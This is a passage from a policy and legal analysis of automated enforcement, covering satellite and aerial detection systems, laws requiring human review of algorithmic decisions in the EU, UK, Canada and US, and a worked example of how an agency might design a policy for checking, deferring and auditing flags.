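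Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 21.1.2026 amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1172* (2026), countries report the errors in hectares. This helps estimate how much public money was misspent, but it is a poor measure of how the system treats people. A hundred mistakes on 0.3-hectare fields count the same as one mistake on a 30-hectare field. The 2018 targets separated land that the agency wrongly refused from land that it wrongly paid for, but a total in hectares does not. Countries should report the number of farmers affected by each kind of error.

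The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/148* (2026) requires a country that finds the same serious weakness two years in a row, without improvement, to draw up an action plan. The country does its own testing, so this safeguard depends on its willingness to identify its own weaknesses.

The annual test has become more important because other checks are disappearing. According to the text published by the Council of the European Union, a law adopted in December 2025 lets countries stop on-the-spot checks for any condition that the satellites monitor. Lawmakers considered these checks redundant and a burden on farmers. From 2026, the annual test leaves out conditions that the system cannot monitor, which countries check through their ordinary controls.

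The exemption from routine inspections is sensible for fields with a clear result. But it depends on whether the system monitors a condition, and the system can do that without reaching a conclusion about a particular field. A field with an inconclusive result could therefore go unvisited. The new rules mention site visits as a possible remedy for inconclusive results but don't require them. A country that gives up routine inspections should use some of the time it saves to visit a random sample of its inconclusive fields.

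### French swimming pools

France's tax administration uses a programme called *Foncier innovant* ("innovative land") to find undeclared property. Fixed swimming pools and extensions raise a home's property tax, and some owners never report them. The software searches aerial photographs, which are sharper than the Sentinel images, for the outlines of pools and buildings and compares them with tax records. The programme began in nine départements in 2021. By August 2022 the administration had found more than 20,000 undeclared pools, worth about €10 million in tax.

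Press reports during the trial put the software's error rate at about 30%, with some of the errors caused by mistaking solar panels for pools. That rate applies to the detections, not the tax bills, because tax staff check the image and the file before writing to the owner to ask for a declaration. Checking an image by eye is quick, so a detector that is wrong three times in ten can still be useful.

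A photograph may clearly show a pool but not whether the owner owes extra tax on it. Owners owe the tax on a pool that they could not move without demolishing it, but not on one that they can take down in the autumn, and the two can look identical from above. In its letter, the tax office should therefore ask what kind of pool it is instead of stating that the owner has failed to declare one.

The tax office is under little pressure to guess, because a built pool will still be there next year and the tax will still be due. Delay does much less harm here than it would with an oil slick. If the owner doesn't answer, the office can compare summer and winter photographs or send somebody to look, so it has no good reason to treat silence as an admission.

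### Brazilian farm loans

In Brazil, the landowner usually has to resolve doubts about illegal clearing. The federal environment agency, Ibama, can forbid the use of illegally cleared land by placing an embargo on it, based on satellite evidence and without a visit. Under Decree 6,514 of 2008, the embargo ends only when the agency decides to lift it, after the owner has submitted documents that regularize the activity. A wrongly accused owner therefore cannot use the land until this process is complete.

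Banks apply a similar test to borrowers. Rural credit rules already barred loans for embargoed land. In December 2024, the National Monetary Council, which sets those rules, issued Resolution 5,193, which also told banks to check whether PRODES, the national space institute's annual map of cleared vegetation, shows clearing on a property after July 2019. The council set the checks to begin in 2026 for larger properties and 2027 for smaller ones. A bank can therefore refuse a loan before any environmental official has examined the case.

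PRODES was designed to measure deforestation, and it maps the loss of native vegetation whether or not the loss was legal. Brazil's Forest Code lets an owner in the Amazon forest clear up to 20% of a property with a permit. A borrower whose land is on the map can respond with such a permit, an agreement to restore the land, or a technical report that disputes the detection. Honest borrowers can therefore still qualify, but they have to find the document or pay for the report while the loan is on hold. A farmer who needs seed in October may lose the season even if the bank accepts the evidence in December.

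Ibama has good reasons for a stricter default than the EU's. It has few inspectors for an enormous territory, and a cleared forest takes decades to recover, which makes overpaying €50 for a meadow trivial by comparison. An owner who cleared land legally should also have a permit, whereas a French owner has no document proving the absence of a pool. It is fair to ask for the permit when the map clearly shows a new clearing.

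Putting the burden of proof on the borrower is less fair when the detection is doubtful, because the borrower must then prove that something did not happen. The institute that drew the map has the images and expertise to recheck it easily, while a smallholder may have neither. State agencies issue most permits, so officials could search those records before a bank asks the borrower for a copy. A better rule would still make the borrower prove that a confirmed clearing was legal, but would give the authorities a short deadline to confirm a disputed one. If they missed the deadline, the bank could make the loan for that season and withhold the next one until someone had checked the land.

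## What the law requires of human involvement

A farmer who loses a payment because of a satellite flag, or a claimant whose benefit stops because of a risk score, may have a legal right to a human decision. Most of the relevant laws focus on whether a person took part in the decision, and much less on whether that person could have caught a mistake.

### When a score counts as a decision

In the EU, the basic rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An enforcement agency will normally need a law that authorises such decisions.

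The leading judgment on the rule is *Case C‑634/21* (2023), from the EU's highest court, the CJEU. A lender had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA said it only provided scores and its clients made the decisions. But the German court handling the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU ruled that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

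The court wanted to close a gap. If it had treated the bank as the only decision-maker, SCHUFA would not have had to tell the woman how it scored her, and the bank could not have told her because it didn't know. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an automated decision that breaches it is unlawful even if nobody complains. A national law that authorises such decisions must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their view and challenge the result. It must also require sound statistical methods and steps to reduce errors.

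The same reasoning probably covers a company that sells fraud scores to a welfare office, if staff stop the payment nearly every time the score is high. It is less certain to apply when one authority both calculates the score and acts on it, because that authority can explain both steps. Even so, an authority is unlikely to avoid Article 22 just by calling its flags advisory.

The "draws strongly" test has the same weakness as an override rate. If 95% of flags lead to a penalty, a court cannot tell from that figure whether the reviewers relied on the software or checked each case and agreed.

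Police and prosecutors work under a separate EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. Consent is not an exception, which makes sense because few people can freely refuse a police officer. The directive also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity or health.

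Both laws therefore allow a country to authorise automatic penalties and involve a human only afterwards, if the penalised person asks. Many people who are wrongly penalised never ask, so this safeguard does not protect them.

### What the AI Act asks of the reviewer

The EU's AI Act goes further by describing what a human overseer must be able to do. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, the supplier of a "high-risk" system must design it so that overseers can:

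- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system.

The second duty only requires the supplier to help reviewers *remain aware* of automation bias, so a warning on the screen might be enough. But a reviewer who knows about the bias can still confirm the flag. In the Commission's own experiment with personnel and banking staff, warning participants about a biased system made no detectable difference. A breach would also be hard to prove, since in any single case an official who over-relied on the software looks much like one who honestly agreed with it.

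Article 26 requires the authority using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This duty could matter more in practice, because an official with 400 flags to review in a morning arguably lacks support, even if the screen is well designed.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face caught on camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. However, EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

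Even where it applies in full, the two-person rule does not require a second kind of evidence. In Detroit's case against Robert Williams, two officers could have separately compared the same two pictures and both confirmed the match. Article 26 gives some further protection by barring police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a face match made from recorded footage.

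### Which enforcement systems are high-risk, and from when

These duties apply only to uses on the Act's high-risk list (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex III*). The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* and *Essential Services* give examples of where the list's boundaries lie. These examples guide authorities but do not bind the courts.

| Use of AI | High-risk under these headings? |
|---|---|
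| Flagging a person's benefit claim for a fraud check | Yes, even if a case handler then decides |
| Predicting whether a detained suspect will reoffend | Yes |
| Singling out possible suspects from personal data | Yes |
| Predicting where burglaries will happen | No |
| Detecting speeding or phone use at the wheel | No |
| Reading number plates | No |
| Detecting weapons in video | No |
| Checking customs consignments | No |

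The Commission's reasoning on benefit claims is sound. A flag can delay or suspend a payment before anyone has made a decision, so it can do harm even when a case handler is involved. This reasoning would cover a model like the one used for Dutch childcare benefits.

The exclusions are harder to defend. These headings would not cover traffic cameras like Queensland's, the plate reader that misread Denise Green's number plate or the gun detector that flagged Taki Allen. The last two each led police to point guns at an innocent person. The Commission asks whether the software assesses a person or only detects an object, which is a poor guide to how officers will respond to an alert. A detector can still be high-risk if it has another function on the list, such as recognising faces.

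Satellite systems that detect manure or oil also seem to fall outside the list, because it has no heading for environmental enforcement. The Act's preamble says that systems for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as law enforcement, so France's system for finding swimming pools is probably outside too. Farm payments are less clear, because the list covers "essential public assistance benefits" and a subsidy paid by the hectare may not be one.

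The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems because technical standards and national supervisors were late. Systems already in use by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A welfare office that installs a fraud detector in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could run it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies. Until then, claimants have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

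### Britain, Canada and the United States

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026, when the provisions on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act does not define the phrase further, but ministers can do so by regulation.

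The new law also now generally allows organisations to make significant decisions automatically, provided they tell the person affected, let them make representations, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Police can withhold these safeguards for certain reasons, such as avoiding prejudice to an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as practicable.

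Whether a flagged person gets the safeguards therefore depends on what counts as "meaningful" involvement. An authority that says its reviewers are meaningfully involved doesn't owe that person any safeguards under these provisions, so it has a reason to call even a cursory check meaningful.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, requires more human involvement when a decision could do more harm. Departments complete a questionnaire that places each system at one of four levels. At the lower two levels, where effects are easy to reverse or short-lived, the system may make decisions without human involvement. At the upper two, where effects are hard to reverse or permanent, people must intervene during the process and make the final decision.

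This is close to what the cost rule recommends, because a wrongful penalty does more harm when nobody can undo it. But under the directive, whether a person must be involved depends only on the decision's impact, not on how often reviewers confirm false flags.

In the United States, the main protection is the constitutional right to due process. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistaken decision together with the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. This test resembles the comparison between W, p and R, but without numbers. An earlier case, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), requires a hearing *before* the state ends welfare payments, because a destitute person cannot wait for an appeal.

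Due process requires notice and a fair chance to respond, but not a human at every step. The strongest argument against a system like Michigan's is therefore that people never received the notice or could not understand the accusation. An authority could address that objection by improving its letters and still let a computer make the initial finding.

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget set more specific rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21. It classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety, whether or not a human oversees that decision. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, train their operators, and provide suitable human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in particular cases. The memorandum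 does not cover state and local bodies such as Michigan's benefits agency and Detroit's police.

### Officials who merely adopt an output

In Europe, a decision may not count as having human involvement if the official named on the file did nothing except press "confirm". In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what the reviewers were qualified to judge. The GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply, so missing records count against them.

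American law is less helpful to the person penalised. The Supreme Court held in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that an official has to consider the evidence before deciding. But when the same dispute returned in 1941, the court said judges should not question officials about how they reached their conclusions. A claimant who suspects rubber-stamping therefore usually has to prove it from documents. Such proof might look like Kristen Mendyk's file in Michigan, where decisions attributed to an examiner went through within seconds at night.

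Requiring genuine human thought can also hurt the person affected by a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Australian tax office had sent a taxpayer a letter that appeared to accept a lump sum in full settlement, including interest. An official had produced the letter by entering details into a template, without considering the resulting text. Two of the three judges held that no decision had been made about the interest, because nobody had gone through the mental process of making one, so the tax office could still pursue it. By the same logic, a rule that invalidates penalties because no official considered them might also invalidate promises that people have relied on.

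### Green's case against relying on human oversight

All these laws assume that a suitable person can catch the software's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws and policy documents from around the world and argues that this assumption is mostly false. Twenty of the documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" oversight.

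Green finds a weakness in each approach. Restrictions on solely automated decisions encourage agencies to add a token reviewer. Human discretion often makes outcomes worse. American judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Nobody defines meaningful oversight, and its usual components (power to override, explanations of the output, and instructions to weigh all factors) have worked poorly in experiments.

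Green's second criticism is that these policies make bad systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court worried that a score predicting the risk of reoffending might be biased or inaccurate, but allowed judges to use it in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, because a score meant to improve sentences has no purpose if it may inform only those that judges would have passed anyway.

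Human oversight also shifts blame to more junior staff. After the wrongful arrest of Williams, Detroit's police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigation. But by the chief's own account the system was wrong 96% of the time, and senior staff had chosen to use it.

In place of these policies, Green proposes that an agency justify a system before adopting it. Some uses should be banned outright. For the rest, the role of the algorithm should depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs:

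| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, using the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People alone decide |
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm mostly or wholly decides | People decide, using the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people and software to work together would first have to show by experiment that the combination improves decisions, testing it with ordinary volunteers and then with its own practitioners. The agency would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the system. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

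The best reply is that human review works when the reviewer has evidence that can expose the error, enough time, and the power to reject the flag. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge can't find the answer to that in a file, so overriding the score may only replace one guess with another. But an officer can check a seatbelt flag against the photograph. Green also acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County, who could consult family records, overrode many erroneous scores.

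Much of Green's argument still holds despite this reply. Green mainly demands that an agency prove its reviewers meet those conditions before anyone faces a penalty, and an agency that believes they do should be able to prove it. Putting the burden of proof on the agency seems right, particularly for risk scores. For simple detections, the agency could meet that burden with a small test of its reviewers on known false flags.

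Measuring whether human oversight is effective is still an unsolved legal problem. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance testing cannot easily assess effectiveness. For example, a regulator can check whether a system has a stop button far more easily than whether tired officials would press it.

Under Green's alternative, a council vote gives little protection to an unpopular minority, since most voters may be content with a harsh system aimed at benefit claimants. The vote also covers only whether to use the software. Someone must still decide the individual case when the photograph is unclear, so an agency that follows Green's procedure also needs a deferral policy.

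### Satellite images as evidence

A human reviewer may have to defend a penalty in court, where the satellite image becomes evidence. American courts readily accept such images. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man accused of illegally re-entering the country said border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. Prosecutors produced a Google Earth image with a marker at the coordinates an agent had recorded for the arrest, which were in the United States.

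The defence objected that this was hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement that nobody could cross-examine. The appeals court disagreed. A plain satellite image, like a photograph, contains no assertion. The marker was an assertion, but the program had placed it automatically from the coordinates, and only a *person's* statement can be hearsay. If somebody had placed and labelled the marker by hand, the hearsay rule would have applied.

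By that logic, a box that a detector draws around a brown streak is not hearsay, though one drawn by an analyst might be. This is odd, because only the analyst can be questioned in court. If the defence challenges a program, the prosecution must still show that it produces reliable results. In August 2025 the US judiciary published a draft rule, Rule 707, that would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to the same reliability standard as expert testimony. It would be hard to show that a detector like Wisconsin's meets that standard, although the underlying image might still be good evidence.

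English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. This helped the Post Office convict branch managers using evidence from faulty accounting software. In 2025, the government asked for views on changing the rule. Even if a court presumes that a satellite recorded the light correctly, it shouldn't also presume that a model correctly attributed that light to manure, because a classifier can work as designed and still be wrong about a particular field.

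Whether the state may observe a property at all is a separate question. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed environmental officials to photograph a factory from an aircraft without a warrant, but suggested that using satellite technology not generally available to the public might require one. Anyone can now buy detailed satellite images, which weakens the case for requiring a warrant. Open farmland has even less protection, because the Court held in 1984 that the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches does not cover open fields.

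Proving the rest of the offence is usually harder. A radar image can show a ship inside a marine reserve without showing its name or whether its nets were in the water. Ships' tracking signals can supply the name, but crews sometimes switch them off. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* notes that authorities have used cases where signals were deliberately switched off to detect and charge vessels fishing illegally, and suggests using the resulting gaps in tracking data to direct patrols and port inspections.

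How much a gap in a vessel's tracking signal proves depends on how the law defines the offence. If the law requires vessels to keep their trackers on, a deliberate gap can itself be the violation, and prosecutors need only rule out a fault. If the offence is fishing in the reserve, the gap shows only that the vessel had an opportunity to fish, and an inspector still has to find the catch, the logbook or a witness. Similarly, under the EU's oil-spill directive, countries verify a satellite alert before it counts as an illegal discharge.

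## Writing a deferral policy: the choices and a worked example

The law leaves most of the design to the agency, which must decide which flags to check, in what order, and what to do with flags that nobody can settle. An invented example helps to quantify the downsides of each choice. Software scans 100,000 sites and puts 600 in a high band, where 90% of flags are real violations, and 2,000 in a middle band, where 20% are. It doesn't flag the other 97,400. The agency can make 1,000 field checks in the season, and its inspectors confirm every real violation they visit.

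### What a flag may trigger by itself

The policy should begin with a list of consequences that no score, however high, can trigger. The strictest version lets a flag start an inquiry and nothing else. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, advised this in 2024 for the tax, benefits and customs services. According to a parliamentary answer published by the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2025), a service without a specific legal basis may use automated selection only to judge whether to take steps such as asking questions or collecting information. Any consequences must wait until an official has handled the case.

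Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), a letter to the tax administration, repeats the further condition that the selection must not automatically have *other* significant effects. Stopping a payment while the file waits for an official would presumably break this condition, even though nobody has made a formal decision on the file.

A looser version lets the computer impose the penalty and offers human review afterwards, perhaps only for small fines that the agency can easily refund. An agency that chooses this cannot call its system human-reviewed just because staff look at a sample. The British regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), treats decisions as automated unless a person assesses each case before the decision takes effect. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains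 that the draft does not cover policing, but the draft will inform a statutory code. Courts will have to take that code into account, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

The table compares four plans. The last three columns give the number of wrong penalties when inspectors wrongly confirm 0%, 2% or 20% of the innocent sites they visit:

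| Plan | Violations penalised | 0% | 2% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise the high band automatically, check nothing | 540 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Penalise the high band automatically, check 1,000 middle-band sites | 740 | 60 | 76 | 220 |
| Check the high band only | 540 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Check the high band and 400 middle-band sites | 620 | 0 | 8 | 76 |

If the agency uses all 1,000 checks either way, it misses 120 more violations when it bans automatic penalties, because 600 checks go to the high band instead of the middle one. If inspectors make no mistakes, the ban also spares 60 innocent people a penalty. The ban is then worthwhile if a wrongful penalty is more than twice as bad as a missed violation.

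### Where to set the bands

If inspectors wrongly confirm 20% of innocent sites, checking both bands leads to 76 wrong penalties, compared with 60 when the agency penalises the high band without inspecting it. Only 12 of the 76 come from the high band, and the other 64 come from the middle band, where 320 of the 400 sites visited are innocent. The agency should therefore keep checking the high band and stop sending inspectors to the middle one.

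The cost rule gives the same answer even for fairly good inspectors. With the running example's costs, a perfect review is worthwhile when a violation is at least 20% likely, so the middle band is exactly at the limit. If inspectors wrongly confirm violations at just 2% of innocent sites, the limit rises to 33%. Even if the inspectors would otherwise be idle and a visit cost nobody anything, checking the middle band would do more harm than good once they wrongly confirmed violations at more than 2.5% of innocent sites.

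Splitting the band might make part of it worth checking. If 400 of the 2,000 cases have some feature that makes them 40% likely to be real, checking those finds 160 violations instead of 80. But each narrower band needs enough checked cases to establish its precision.

The bands also need a separate category for cases the software cannot judge. Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025) reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, lists as a myth the belief that systems reliably hand unusual cases to people. The agency should therefore write down the conditions under which the software may judge a case, such as the permitted dates, sensors and cloud cover, and log every case that falls outside them. OMB, the White House budget office, recognises that AI can create risks when it "silently declines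 to take an action".

### Who reviews, and what they see first

Assigning one reviewer per case takes the least staff time. For decisions with legal effects, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls for more than one reviewer, working independently, with a documented way to break ties. The checklist is a self-assessment tool, not a legal test. Two visits to every high-band site would take 1,200 checks, more than the agency has available.

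Sending a second inspector only where the first has confirmed a violation would take fewer checks. Suppose inspectors wrongly confirm violations at 20% of innocent sites and the agency makes 400 checks in the middle band. It could visit 294 sites there and revisit the 106 or so where the first inspector confirms a violation. If the two inspectors err independently, the agency penalises 599 violations and 21 innocent sites across both bands, instead of 620 and 76.

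The order in which reviewers see information also matters. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation paper, warns that people anchor on whatever they see first, so a label such as "potential fraudster" or a risk score in red can sway them before they reach the evidence. Under the EDPS checklist, however, outputs should come with confidence scores. An agency can satisfy both by showing reviewers the photographs and permits, recording their provisional answer, and only then revealing the score. This takes longer, but experiments on automation bias give it some support. An inspector on site may not need the score.

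Reviewers also need a practical way to reject a flag. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a manager who sees at once that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee but has never been told how to change the system. Harsh punishment for mistakes can also make reviewers reluctant to overrule the software.

### When flags outnumber checks

With 2,600 flags and 1,000 checks, at least 1,600 flags will go unchecked. A manager may try to check more of them by making inspectors work faster. Suppose the inspectors double their checks to 2,000 and, in their hurry, wrongly confirm violations at 20% of innocent sites instead of 2%. The agency finds 820 violations instead of 620, but wrong penalties rise from 8 to 236.

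Speed may also do harm that takes longer to appear. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people who had come to rely on a system's direct answers became worse at noticing even obvious errors. It recommends testing whether staff can still catch failures after repeated exposure, which a test in their first week would not show.

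The EDPS checklist includes setting a maximum workload per shift and giving reviewers no other duties during review. It doesn't specify the maximum, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says there is no ideal time per case because it depends on the context. An agency can calculate its own maximum by timing careful reviews and dividing the available hours by the time per review.

The policy must then say what happens to the overflow. Letting the software decide those cases would bring back automatic penalties on the days when nobody has time to notice mistakes. Keeping every flag open allows a later check, which makes sense for an illegal building but not for an oil slick. It also leaves many innocent people under suspicion without knowing it. For evidence that fades, it seems better to let unchecked flags expire after a fixed period, record them as "not checked", and not count them against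 the owner later. If the agency checks 400 middle-band sites and lets the rest expire, it misses about 320 violations. Publishing that number would help lawmakers decide whether to pay for more inspectors.

Staff also need a rule for choosing among cases with similar scores. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens points out that a list sorted alphabetically by place can make someone in Amsterdam more likely to face investigation than someone in Zoetermeer. Drawing lots avoids this and makes the results representative of the score band. Choosing by expected benefit finds more violations, but only if the agency can tell which cases are more promising.

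### Who gets the benefit of unresolved doubt

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 checks are inconclusive, and 62 of those cases are violations, the same share as among all the checked sites. Closing all 100 cases would let 62 violations go unpunished, while penalising all 100 would punish 38 innocent people. Under the running example's assumptions about how bad each error is, penalising them all is about six times as bad as closing them all.

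The agency could instead ask the owner for proof, but, as with Brazilian farm loans, that is fair only when the owner should have the missing document. The default can also vary with the amount at stake, as in the EU's proposed thresholds for farm payments.

A strict default in the owner's favour is hard to accept when waiting is dangerous. If a site may be leaking into a drinking-water supply, the agency could order work to stop for two days while somebody checks. The order should lapse unless an official renews it. Otherwise, a temporary precaution can become a penalty because nobody reviewed it.

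### Notice and appeal

An agency can send the notice with the penalty, or describe the evidence and invite a reply before it decides. Asking first delays enforcement and gives some offenders time to hide evidence. But replying is easier than appealing a penalty, so the agency will probably hear from more of the people it has wrongly flagged.

ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another part of the British draft, requires an organisation that makes an automated decision to explain that particular decision and how to challenge it. A general description of the system is not enough. *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, covers human decisions as well. It recommends telling people whether an algorithmic tool "provided a meaningful basis" for an enforcement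 action. A useful notice would include the image, its date, the rule and the name of the office that checked it.

Appeals take up inspectors' time too. The ICO draft requires organisations to respond within a month, with up to two more months for complex cases. The last plan, with 2% wrongly confirmed, penalises 628 people. If 10% of them appeal and each appeal needs a fresh visit, the agency must hold back about 63 checks. If those checks come from the middle band, the agency finds 13 fewer violations.

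The agency must also decide whether people have to pay a penalty while their appeal is pending. Suspending the penalty encourages some hopeless appeals, but requiring payment first discourages people who cannot spare the money from appealing. Suspension seems the better default for large sums, because a refund months later may not repair the damage.

### Random audits

If the agency moves 50 checks from the middle band to randomly chosen unflagged sites, it finds about 10 fewer violations but gets its only evidence, though limited, about the other 97,400 sites. If all 50 sites are clean, the share of unflagged sites in violation is probably below 6%, but that could still mean more than 5,000 missed violations.

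If the true share were 1%, the software would have missed more violations than it flagged, yet the audit would have only a 40% chance of finding even one of those it missed. At 5%, the chance would be 92%. One year's audits can therefore reveal a gross failure, but they are too few to measure an ordinary one. Five years of clean audits would reduce the upper limit to about 1.2%, if conditions stayed the same.

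Inspectors' errors can easily overwhelm the result. If they wrongly confirm violations at 2% of clean sites, 50 clean sites will produce one false violation on average, and each violation in the audit represents almost 2,000 sites. The agency should send a second inspector to check every violation the audit finds.

Those second visits have another use. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests adding randomly chosen people to the cases the algorithm selected, so that reviewers cannot blindly trust it. If inspectors don't know which visits are audits, the second visits measure how often inspectors wrongly confirm innocent sites. The measured rate will probably be a little too low, because an ordinary clean field is easier to clear than one with a hedge that looks like manure. Even so, measuring it is probably the most valuable use of 50 audits, since the whole case for checking the middle band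 depends on that rate.

Field audits don't cover the decisions staff make at their desks. For those, the EDPS checklist suggests examining a fixed share of decision logs, for example 10%, and including different outcomes. A sample of penalties alone would leave out any real violations that staff dismissed.

### Results that suspend the system

The agency should choose its stopping rules before the season starts, because managers who have announced a successful programme will be reluctant to stop it. The EDPS checklist says operators should be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisals. OMB requires federal agencies to stop any high-impact use of AI that does not meet OMB's minimum practices. Neither gives a numerical threshold for stopping a system because of poor results, so the agency has to set its own.

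The agency could suspend penalties if inspectors wrongly confirm four or more of 50 innocent audit sites. This would happen less than 2% of the time if their true error rate is 2%, and more than 99% of the time if it is 20%. For the software, the trigger could be 18 or more false flags in 100 high-band checks. That has about a 1% chance of happening if 90% of high-band flags are correct, and is almost certain if only 70% are. Successful challenges are a useful third signal, because the ICO draft treats regular reversals as a sign that the system may be at fault.

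More sensitive triggers detect problems sooner but also interrupt enforcement more often when nothing is wrong. The agency can limit the disruption by suspending only the penalties and letting the scans and visits continue. Someone outside the enforcement team should decide when to resume, and staff should recheck the penalties issued since the last satisfactory test.

The EDPS checklist goes further and says that a system needing frequent human intervention to work properly should not go into use until its designers have fixed it. That makes sense for software that decides cases, but for software that searches for them it would rule out the middle band, where a good inspector rejects four flags in five, and most of the satellite programmes that have found real violations. For a search tool, a better warning sign is a rejection rate that differs from what the agency expected.

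### What the example leaves out

The example treats all penalties as equally severe. If a wrongful penalty were only as bad as a missed violation, as might be true of a small fine that the agency readily refunds, the cost rule would favour penalising cases in the high band automatically, because the band's 90% precision is above the 80% at which review would stop being worthwhile. One detector may therefore need a separate policy for each penalty it can lead to.

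The counts also don't account for deterrence. Suppose penalties halve violations in the high band while the 60 false flags remain. Precision falls to 82%, and the 18-in-100 rule has about an even chance of suspending a system that is working well. Staff should check whether violations have fallen or false flags have risen before blaming the software.

Appeals would reduce the number of wrong penalties that stand. If a quarter of the 60 innocent people penalised automatically appealed and won, 45 wrong penalties would remain. Correcting the other 15 would also take staff time, so the example understates the work that automatic penalties create.

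Offenders can adapt as well. Someone who learns that inspectors visit only flagged sites might start dumping waste under trees, where the satellite cannot detect it. Fifty audits will not deter this, because each unflagged site has about a one in 2,000 chance of a visit. ACUS's *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) accepts that preventing such gaming can justify disclosing less about an enforcement system. An agency could publish its cost ratio, error rates and rules for doubtful cases, but keep the current thresholds and visit schedule secret. An outside auditor should still see them, since the public would otherwise have only the agency's word that they exist and that staff follow them.

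### The objection that the numbers are false precision

An agency rarely knows whether 90% or 80% of the cases in a band are real violations, and nobody has measured whether a wrongful penalty is ten times as bad as a missed violation. Writing such figures into a policy can make guesses look like findings. Staff may also stop asking whether a particular penalty makes sense. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens similarly warns that a long list of questions about human review can hide the fact that the decision itself is unethical.

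These are real dangers, but an agency with 2,600 flags and capacity for 1,000 checks will leave 1,600 flags unchecked whether or not it writes a rule. Without a written rule, whoever sorts the list chooses which ones, and people outside the office cannot object to the choice because they don't know about it. The Dutch tax administration is an example of where this can lead. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the administration was using more than 100 selection tools, one dating from the mid-1990s. For 40% of the tools, the selection criteria came from general experience, and for almost 15% nobody had recorded how the criteria were chosen. In a few cases the administration did not know whether a human was involved.

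A written policy can also give ranges and identify which decisions depend on a guess. With the running example's costs, checking the high band is the right choice at any precision from about 73% to 97%, even if inspectors wrongly confirm 20% of innocent sites, so an agency can safely make that decision with rough figures. In the middle band, the right choice changes when that error rate reaches a threshold of at most 2.5%. An agency that hasn't measured its inspectors' error rate should take no action on sites in that band until it has.
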